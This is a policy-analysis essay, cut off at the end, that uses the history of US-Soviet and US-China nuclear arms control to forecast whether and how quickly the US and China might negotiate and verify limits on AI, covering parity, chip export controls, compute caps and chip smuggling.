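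Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called the China-Russia-US summit a landmark and a "peace summit" in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026). Xi told Putin and Trump that their three countries should set up crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, according to Xiong's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). He was asking for a communication channel, the type of agreement that Washington and Moscow found easiest to reach. Xi also said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", which is almost word for word what China was proposing in 1964.

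The Arms Control Association pointed out that Xi did not repeat China's condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will engage in arms control. Six weeks earlier, in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), the Shanghai news site Guancha had still given that condition as Beijing's position and described three-way disarmament talks as unfair, unreasonable and unworkable for China. The omission may reflect a real change in position, but Xi may also have been polite as a host, and one omission from one statement is weak evidence.

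Trump described the Chinese position differently that morning on Fox News. He said the Chinese offer to stop building weapons if the United States gives up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing to do for me". If this is accurate, Beijing has moved from demanding equality in 2020 to offering terms that would leave the United States with some 3,000 warheads. But this is Trump's paraphrase of a private conversation, and nobody on the Chinese side has confirmed it.

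Moscow was less enthusiastic. Putin called the format "useful and substantive" but acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three. Ryabkov said, however, that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, as reported in Kommersant's *Рябков: оснований продолжать диалог по контролю над ядерным оружием пока нет* (2026).

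Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that analysts "didn't anticipate major arms-control outcomes". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy", and told AP that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. Vladimir Zakharov, a Russian diplomat, had predicted to Sputnik that China would accept working groups at most and would ask for American cuts in Asia in return, but the leaders did not announce any working groups.

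There has been little follow-up. Wang promised working-level coordination. On 25 November Yuri Ushakov, a Putin aide, said that the three foreign ministries would keep discussing the subjects raised in Shenzhen and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков: Россия, Китай и США продолжат обсуждать снижение ядерных рисков* (2026). By early December nobody had announced a first session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida.

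China will now discuss nuclear risks with the United States and Russia, but it has not agreed to negotiate reductions with them. Officials from the three countries were already meeting in the P5 process, which has also included Britain and France since 2010. Its most recent session was in New York in the week of 5 October (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). P5 sessions are infrequent and have never involved heads of state, whereas the Shenzhen talks included the three leaders, without Britain and France. A forecaster should therefore keep measuring the time to three-way limits from 2019, and measure the progress of the risk dialogue separately from 19 November 2026.

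### Whether 600 warheads are a reason to refuse AI limits

China's stated objection is that it has far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia. It has more than 600, while they are each believed to have more than 5,000. The strength of this objection depends on the proposed limit.

If the United States, Russia and China each halved their arsenals, China would have 300 warheads and the others 2,500 each. If a surprise strike then destroyed 90 per cent of either force (an invented figure), China would have 30 warheads left to retaliate with and the United States 250. Thirty might not be enough to deter an attacker, particularly one with missile defences. A freeze would be less dangerous for China but would keep each of the other arsenals about eight times the size of its own. A common ceiling could let China build more. Under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for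 each side, China could more than double its arsenal. No US government has publicly offered Beijing that deal, presumably because it would look like permission for a build-up.

The same distinction applies to AI. A freeze on training compute at present levels would lock in the leading country's advantage, and Beijing could object to it for the same reason it gives about warheads. A common ceiling above what either country now uses would constrain the leader first. If China is behind, that ceiling should appeal to it, and Washington would be reluctant.

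Being behind may matter less in AI than in nuclear weapons. A nuclear force too small to survive an attack fails as a deterrent, whereas a model somewhat worse than the best one is still useful for nearly everything. But being behind could also matter more in AI. China could remain far behind in warheads for fifty years because a few hundred are enough to deter. If its leaders come to believe that the most capable AI will determine which country is richer and stronger, second place may not be acceptable to them, and they would resist any cap that kept them there more stubbornly than they have resisted nuclear caps.

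China could also set a condition for AI talks like the one it sets for nuclear talks, with "lift the chip controls first" in place of "make deep cuts first". Washington would be about as reluctant to meet that condition, and talks on a limit might then wait for years without either side formally refusing.

### Inferiority or distrust

There are two explanations for China's refusal to negotiate over nuclear weapons, and they lead to different forecasts for AI. If China refuses because it has fewer warheads, it would consider limits wherever it is closer to equal or the terms do not lock in a gap. If it refuses because it distrusts binding limits and disclosure themselves, AI talks will stall over the same two issues.

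China has accepted inspections before, so the claim that distrust keeps it from negotiating is too strong. In 1997 it accepted inspections on its northern border and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit chemical plants. Its record also doesn't fit well with the claim that it won't negotiate from a weaker position. In 2009 it agreed with Russia that each would notify the other of ballistic missile launches, even though Russia's arsenal was many times larger. It had also signed the nuclear test ban after 45 tests, when the United States had conducted more than 1,000, though perhaps it had learned enough from its own tests by then.

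A narrower distrust, of disclosure to the United States in particular, is harder to dismiss. A small force survives partly by being hard to find, and an inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are. According to Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), mainstream Chinese analysts take American debates about disarming an enemy's nuclear forces as evidence that Washington is preparing to fight a nuclear war. Zhao sees "little foreseeable prospect" of immediate agreements and attributes much of the difficulty to each side reading the other's precautions as threats. On this account, China is secretive because its arsenal is weaker, and it might become less secretive if the arsenals became more equal.

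China's reason for keeping its warheads secret would carry over only partly to AI. Knowing how many operations went into training a Chinese model would not help anyone destroy it. But a list of China's data centres and the chips inside them would help US officials enforce export controls, and would show the US what to target in a war. China therefore has a motive to hide its data centres and chips that is independent of its nuclear weapons.

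This year's quiet nuclear contacts are the best current evidence, but they are unclear. American and Chinese officials met on the sidelines of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca to discuss risk reduction and new ways of verifying, though not an arms control agreement, according to Govorit Moskva's *WSJ*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. In October CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories and that China had raised the idea first, as summarised in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). If China did raise it first, that would seriously weaken the distrust reading. But three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed the visits.

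China's public displays are less revealing. In March it took ambassadors from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing, Guancha reported. The United States accuses China of a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020, with a force of about 10 tons, which China denies. A US official repeated the charge on 8 October at a public event in New York that several diplomats found confrontational. If the accusation is right, China broke a ban it had signed, and forecasters would have more reason to distrust China. The dispute is also a warning for AI agreements, because the two governments can't agree on what happened even with a worldwide network of sensors monitoring for explosions.

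Neither reading explains the suspension of July 2024, when Beijing complained about Taiwan rather than numbers or inspectors. The embassy's condition in October 2026, that Washington respect China's key interests, sounds similar. Some of the refusals may come from bargaining over other issues, or from resentment. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), written from a Chinese perspective, says in summary that Washington "never took Chinese concerns seriously". Forecasters should treat such refusals as a separate risk that could interrupt talks on any subject, including AI, whichever reading is right.

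To tell inferiority from distrust, it helps to look for requests that involve a limit without much disclosure, or disclosure without a limit.

| Observation | If inferiority explains the refusals | If distrust explains them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to working nuclear sites, or regular launch notices to Washington | China agrees to some | China declines or offers retired sites | Reports of informal discussion, no agreement |
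| A common nuclear ceiling well above 600 warheads | China bargains over the number | China objects to being counted | No public offer |
| Growth of China's arsenal towards the other two | China becomes more willing to negotiate | No change | Nearly double the 2020 estimate, and Xi left out the old condition in Shenzhen |
| A list of AI incidents that each side must report | China agrees to specifics | China keeps the list vague | Incident channel agreed, triggers not public |

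Some of these observations would be stronger evidence than others. Suppose a forecaster gives each reading a 50 per cent probability, and sees a 30 per cent chance that China opens a working nuclear site to Americans by the end of 2027 if inferiority is the explanation, but a 10 per cent chance if distrust is. If China opens a site, the probability of the inferiority reading rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or 44 per cent. Another year of silence on nuclear visits is therefore weak evidence, because it is likely under both readings. The list of AI incidents is a better test, since a government whose only worry is being outnumbered has no reason to refuse it, and the result may be known within months.

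The present record somewhat favours inferiority over distrust as the explanation, perhaps 60 per cent to 40, mainly because of the border agreement and the launch notices to Russia. If inferiority is the explanation, and the terms on offer do not lock in a gap, a proposal for an AI limit might lead to a first session about as quickly as US–Soviet proposals did, with an even chance within two years. If distrust is the explanation, the three-way nuclear talks are the closer comparison, and Gott's rule gives about a 20 per cent chance that they will open in the next two years. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or a 38 per cent chance of a first session within two years of a serious proposal by either government.

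## Judging how evenly the two sides are matched

That estimate concerns China's willingness to start talks. Washington may be the more reluctant side on AI because it believes it is ahead. As with warheads, the side that is behind would resist a freeze, and the side that is ahead would resist a common ceiling. This is why, according to a familiar argument about the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could agree on strategic limits only once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up and neither side had much of a lead to protect.

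### The parity argument and the treaties

The early record fits the argument well. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Baruch Plan would have let it keep them until international controls were working, which Moscow would not accept. When Washington suggested a freeze on strategic vehicles in January 1964, it had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. By the time SALT opened, each side had roughly 1,000.

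SALT I was less equal than one would think from the argument. It held the United States to 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and let the Soviet Union have about 1,600. Nixon could accept this because the United States had far more bombers and more than twice as many strategic warheads, and the agreement capped neither. So the two sides had parity only in that each led on some measures. Many senators still disliked the arrangement, and Congress asked that any future treaty give both sides equal numbers, as SALT II did.

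The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a partial counterexample. The two countries signed it in 1963, when the United States had roughly seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But the treaty didn't limit either side's arsenal, so it didn't lock in their relative strength.

The INF Treaty is harder to explain. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846, so the side with more missiles gave up about twice as many. But both sides ended at zero, which Moscow had rejected when Reagan proposed it in November 1981. At that time the Soviet Union had hundreds of these missiles and the United States had deployed none in Europe. Moscow agreed after American missiles had arrived in West Germany, within about ten minutes' flight of Soviet territory, and after Gorbachev had come to power wanting to spend less on arms. It is difficult to separate those two causes, but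 either way the treaty suggests that the side that is ahead will make the larger cut if the other side has something it badly wants removed. It is weak evidence that the side that is ahead will give up an advantage for nothing.

The leading country's willingness to accept a limit also depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government values the safety gained from an AI limit at 55 and the lead in AI at 100. Under a common ceiling, Washington's expected loss is 100 × *q*, where *q* is its chance of otherwise staying ahead. Under a freeze, Beijing's expected loss is 100 × *r*, where *r* is its chance of otherwise catching up. If both think the United States has an 80 per cent chance of staying ahead, Washington rejects the ceiling because it would lose 80 to gain 55, but Beijing can accept the freeze because it would lose only 20. If Beijing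 instead thinks its chance of catching up is 60 per cent, it would lose 60 and so rejects the freeze as well, and neither design works.

Unequal governments can therefore reach a deal if they agree about the odds, and being fairly equal doesn't guarantee one, because each side may still expect to win. By the time of SALT I, both sides could count missile silos from space, which left limited room for that kind of disagreement, but there is a lot of room for it in AI.

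### Five ways to measure the AI gap

Model capability is the usual measure, and the gap looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent. These figures may not rest on the same tests, so a forecaster shouldn't read them as a trend. A small percentage can also hide a large difference, because two models that both answer nearly all the easy questions may be far apart on the hard ones.

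Measuring the lag in months avoids some of this. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale. It found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

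Even the lag for a single model depends on the scale. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated that it was about a month and a half behind the frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's scale. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong, while Epoch's scale adjusts for how hard each test is.

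Both figures measure the time since an American model last had Kimi K3's score. A government deciding whether to accept a freeze would care more about how long it needs to match today's best model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match it around the end of the year, nearly nine months later. The true lag may be longer if American companies keep their strongest models to themselves. In early December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

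For dangerous abilities, which an agreement would be most likely to cover, the gap looks wider. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. UK AISI had earlier found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

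The United States has far more AI computing power than China. It acquired 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 and 78 per cent of that added in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has 18 per cent of the chips but about 10 per cent of the total computing power, because many of its chips are slower. The gap in computing power was therefore widening while the gap in models narrowed. Fortune's Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, attributed the narrowing to efficiency. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts thought this explained only part of the narrowing.

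China is even further behind in making advanced chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia, and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

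China is ahead in open-weight models. Kimi K3 beat every earlier open-weight model in the British and American cyber tests, and the previous leader was also Chinese. In a ChinaFile discussion, the editors wrote that Chinese firms are arguably also ahead in industrial deployment and in adoption across the Global South. One contributor, however, argued in June that the US lead in model capability was widening and that Chinese developers still take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley.

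US officials can thus point to computing power and conclude that their lead will last, while Chinese officials can point to the narrowing gap in test scores and conclude that it won't. Both a ceiling and a freeze fail when the two sides hold these opposing views.

The SALT I negotiators dealt with this problem by letting each side keep an advantage. In a similar AI agreement, the United States might accept a limit on training compute while China restricts the release of its most dangerous open-weight models. Washington has some reason to want those restrictions, since the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. China's open-weight models could have roughly the same role in such a bargain as American missiles in Europe had in the INF talks. But negotiators would have to decide how strict a compute limit to trade for how strict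 a limit on model releases, and there is no agreed way to compare the two.

### Chip controls as part of the bargaining

The United States also works to keep its lead by banning sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as the company's second tier, AsiaOne reported.

In mid-November, days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued another rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot buy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data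 centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

Washington had no comparable way to preserve its lead in missiles. The United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and other technology to the Soviet Union, but Soviet factories kept building missiles, and by the late 1960s American leaders could see that their advantage was disappearing. They therefore gave up little by accepting limits. Chip controls raise *q*, the American estimate of the chance of staying ahead, so the United States would give up more by accepting a common ceiling. The controls already limit China without its consent or any American concession, so a treaty has to look better to Washington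 than keeping them.

On the other hand, the export controls give the United States something to trade, since Beijing has long wanted relief from them. A deal to ease them might be quicker to reach than one on the models themselves, because no one has to count anything before Washington issues a licence.

But relief from chip controls seems to be losing value to Beijing. The controls were absent from the Trump–Xi meeting in May, partly because China was building its own chip industry and was in less of a hurry to have them lifted, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200. He took this as a sign that they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. China may still want better chips than the H200, but Washington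 is least willing to sell those.

A president may also lose the power to offer relief from the controls without Congress. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China, Tang reported, and the House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely. That is probably the least promising outcome for an agreement, because partial relief may be too little to win a Chinese concession and partial enforcement still gives Beijing a grievance.

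The dispute over chips hasn't blocked all agreement. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test relations, but within days of the curbs, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect that understanding. A statement of principle doesn't reduce either side's computing power, so it is easy to keep separate from the chip dispute.

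### Limits on things that companies own

Private contractors built American missiles, but the government owned the missiles. A president who signed an arms treaty was promising to change what his own armed forces did. Companies own most frontier AI, so a government that accepts a limit must make its companies obey. Those companies have customers, investors and lobbyists, and a foreign inspector would want to see many of their trade secrets.

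China may find it easier than the United States to promise that all its companies would respect a cap. Its government has issued dozens of binding and non-binding documents on AI, as a ChinaFile contributor pointed out, while the United States has mostly relied on existing law. Another contributor described this year's US executive order on testing models before release as voluntary. Washington would probably need new legislation before it could make the same promise.

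The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also reaches into private industry, gives some idea of the delay. The United States ratified it in April 1997. Congress took another 18 months, until October 1998, to pass the law that made American companies comply, and international inspectors first visited their plants in 2000, about three years after ratification. All of this delay came after the treaty was signed. Companies can also slow the earlier stages, because negotiators have to learn from them what rules would be workable.

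Developers cannot recall every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas engineers can cut up a missile while inspectors watch. A limit on release can therefore cover only future models, and negotiators will have to decide what to do about the ones already in circulation.

Private ownership could also speed up an agreement. Only a few companies in each country train the most capable models, so each government has few to persuade. The chief executives of major AI firms published a letter this year warning that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. Companies that want a rule may help a government write it, though they will presumably prefer rules that also bind their competitors.

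### How much to adjust each timeline

Unequal sides often agree on warnings and conduct, so the parity argument should hardly change forecasts for agreements of that kind. Washington and Moscow set up the Hotline in the same year as the test ban, when the American arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one. The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime safety talks in 1998, agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, and adopted rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014. China's military was much weaker than America's in 1998 and 2008, and still weaker in 2014. Using these agreements has been harder than signing them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

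Limits need a larger adjustment because a bargain between different kinds of advantage takes time to design. In SALT I, the two sides were deadlocked for about a year over matters such as whether to count American aircraft based in Europe, until they agreed in May 1971 to postpone most of that question. SALT I's 30 months already include this delay, so a forecaster should add time only for the extra difficulty of AI, where the advantages are less alike and companies own them. Adding six to 18 months seems reasonable for a limit without inspection, and 12 to 24 months for one with inspection. These additions are judgements and could easily be wrong by a year.

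| Type of agreement | Past median, first session to signature | Adjustment | Adjusted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Days to about two months | None | Unchanged |
| Communication channel, including an incident channel | 14 months | Up to 3 months, since companies may see an incident first | 14 to 17 months |
| Rule of conduct for armed forces | 7 months | None | 7 months |
| Limit without inspection | 44 months | Add 6 to 18 months | 50 to 62 months |
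| Verified limit with inspection | 72 months | Add 12 to 24 months | 84 to 96 months |

If a limit must bind companies before a forecasting question counts it, a further one to three years after signature is plausible.

The delay also lowers the chance of a signature within five years from 40 per cent to 30, because adding 12 months to each of the ten past attempts at a limit pushes the 1963 test ban past that deadline. With so few cases, any delay between four months and two years gives the same result. China's reluctance is no reason to change the 38 per cent chance of a first session within two years, since that figure already allows for a weaker side's fear that a limit would lock in the gap. It does not allow for an American government that prefers its chip controls to any talks on a cap, and a forecaster who expects that should lower it, perhaps to 30 per cent.

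## Finding something to count and a way to check it

A verified limit needs a unit that both governments can count and a way of counting that both will allow. Even if the US and China agreed on who is ahead in AI, they would still have to choose a unit, and that choice would largely determine whether inspectors have to cross a border.

### How nuclear limits became checkable

SALT I limited launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines, rather than the warheads that do the damage. According to Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, this was because nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspection, which Moscow refused, whereas satellites could in theory detect launchers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes the refusal to Soviet fears of espionage. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation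 Treaty I* notes that intensive research had already gone into ways of checking a deal without entering the other side's territory. The agreements therefore relied on national technical means, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

Launchers were easy to count, but limiting them did not limit warheads. Both sides spent the 1970s fitting more warheads to each missile, so their strategic arsenals grew by thousands of warheads without breaking the launcher limits.

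The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles, and a missile is much easier to hide than a silo. The two sides exchanged data on where their missiles were and let inspectors check it. According to FAS, from July 1988 each country also had up to 30 inspectors living outside the gates of a plant in the other country that had made missiles. The Soviets at Magna, Utah, and the Americans at Votkinsk, Russia, checked the vehicles that came out. Votkinsk still made a longer-range missile that looked much like a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed the rail cars.

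START I added rules that counted each type of missile as an agreed number of warheads, however many it carried, so a Soviet SS-18 counted as ten. Inspectors under these treaties mostly counted objects and measured their length, according to Baker. They visited only sites the other side had declared, and governments relied on satellites and spies to find any secret ones.

A similar rule could work for AI. Negotiators could treat every declared data centre as if it had spent all its time training, regardless of its actual use. The rule would be simple to apply but would punish companies that use most of their chips to serve customers.

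### How long negotiators spent on verification

Verification took up little of the 30 months of SALT I negotiations, because the satellites used for monitoring were already in orbit and the Soviet Union had ruled out any verification beyond them. It took up most of the 57 months of the test ban talks.

The INF talks fall in between. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in principle at Reykjavik in October 1986, nearly five years after the talks began, and the United States presented a draft treaty the following March, according to FAS. The signing came 14 months after Reykjavik and nine months after the draft. If negotiators spent all that time on inspection, it took between an eighth and a fifth of the 72 months. They were also settling other matters, but they left some inspection details for later. The two governments did not agree on the equipment and procedures at the factory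 gates until December 1989, two years after the signing, FAS notes.

START I has no comparable date to count from. The other three suggest that working out inspections takes perhaps a year once both governments accept them in principle, and that arguing over whether to accept them can take much longer. A forecaster should therefore focus more on when Beijing and Washington each agree to admit inspectors to data centres than on the technical agenda that follows.

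Some agreements had no verification of their own. The Hotline and the 1985 Geneva statement needed none. The Moscow Treaty did limit weapons, but it relied on some of START I's verification while that treaty lasted. Baker writes that US intelligence could not confidently verify Russian compliance after START I ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. Relying on such expectations is risky. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for about twenty years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also had no inspections.

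### Five units for AI

A declassified study from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs US spy satellites, concluded that limits on the number of weapons are generally easier to verify than limits on their quality. The same is probably true of AI. The units below are ordered roughly from quantity to quality.

| Unit | What the other side can observe | What a government can hide | What the unit misses |
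|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and the output of a few factories | Smuggled chips, and home-made ones if no inspector visits the factory | What the chips are doing |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, from space | Small or disguised sites | Whether a site trains models or serves customers |
| Training compute | With access, power use and computer logs | An undeclared run inside a declared site | Better algorithms, and computation after training |
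| Models | Public releases | Unreleased models and copies | How dangerous each model is |
| Capabilities | Test results, if testers can run the model | Abilities a developer has trained the model not to show | Abilities that nobody thought to test |

Chips are the closest thing AI has to missiles that can be counted, because a few companies make them and they are hard to copy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Governments could follow each new chip from those factories to a registered data centre. But Chinese factories making chips for Huawei are outside that supply chain, so tracking China's own chips would require inspectors inside its factories.

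Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them to equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. They divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this measure is incomplete. Negotiators would have to agree on a better one or accept the error, as US and Soviet negotiators did with the SS-18.

Models are the worst unit to count, because a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fits on a portable drive, and satellites can't detect someone copying it.

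Governments' real concern is what AI models can do. British and American testers could measure Kimi K3's cyber skills without China's help because the model's weights were public. To test an unreleased model, they would need the developer to give them access, and they would have to trust that the model was the developer's best.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, at the precision that developers commonly use for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip does

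4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

and the run needs

10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), including their servers. At that rate, the run would need 32 MW, roughly what 25,000 American homes use.

A site of that size is hard to miss because it needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small building. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that. Four is a tiny sample, but there is a good reason for the difference: a data centre of about 1 MW can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel.

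A satellite still can't tell what the chips inside a data centre are computing. The world probably has several hundred data centres above 10 MW, perhaps more than 1,000, and most do nothing that a treaty would ban. A government might also succeed in disguising a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is actively concealing them, and 32,000 is well inside that range.

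Four proposed caps on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so the highest would allow 1,000 times as much compute as the lowest.

| Cap on operations | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | View from a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW | Three or four shipping containers |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | Stands out unless disguised |
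| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW | Very hard to disguise |

Better algorithms move a dangerous model up this table. If developers learn to build the same model with a tenth of the operations, a run that needed 32,000 chips needs only 3,200, which makes it legal under the cap and hard to detect. The treaty parties can lower the cap to 10^25, but then they must find much smaller sites. They could also restrict research to try to slow algorithmic progress, but monitoring what researchers work on is much more intrusive than counting chillers. Chip controls do not cover research restrictions, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how governments might check them inside countries that sign.

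A developer can also use fewer chips at each site without any new ideas. Spreading the run over a year instead of 90 days cuts the requirement to about 7,900 chips and 8 MW, and splitting the 90-day run across eight sites puts 4,000 chips at each. Training across distant sites is slower because the chips have to exchange data, but methods that exchange less data have reduced the slowdown. Verifying an agreement would therefore require adding up a developer's computation across all its sites and over a long period, using the developer's records as well as pictures of its buildings.

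Computation after training is even harder to cap. A developer can train a model with just under 10^26 operations, then use as many again to reward it for correct answers, or let it work longer on each question. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare has a separate, lower cap on computation after training. But the chips used to improve a model may be in the same building as those used to answer customers' questions, and they look identical from outside.

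### Smuggled chips and the starting count

Arms treaties began with each side declaring what it had. A declaration of China's AI chips would be hard to check, because many of them arrived illegally.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Epoch AI used two methods. The first took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sold. The methods gave similar medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which is reassuring, though both relied on some of the same press reports.

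The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that gets detected, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The gap between its low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100s, enough for about 40 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Missile silos could be counted far more accurately.

Trade records show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

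A criminal case in New York shows how a count can be wrong even when inspectors visit in person. US prosecutors allege that three people used a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer, Super Micro, and sent many of them on to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes thousands of non-working replicas laid out in a warehouse for inspection. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the manufacturer's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers there in August 2025, which prosecutors say were dummies. Four months later, just before a US government inspection, a camera recorded a broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Of the three defendants, the broker pleaded guilty in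 November 2026, another has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large.

An inspector could defeat that trick by switching the servers on and running a calculation on them. Chips that never appear in any warehouse are a harder problem. Declaring them could expose the sellers to prosecution, so a treaty might need to grant amnesty to the sellers of any chips that China declares by a certain date. Congress would probably dislike that.

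The problem is less severe than it looks, for two reasons. First, the smugglers were evading American export law, which doesn't bind buyers inside China, so their success does not show that the Chinese government would cheat on a treaty it had signed. Second, chips lose value as faster ones appear. If governments tracked every new chip, a hidden stock from 2025 would matter less each year, whereas a hidden missile could remain dangerous for decades.

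### What researchers propose

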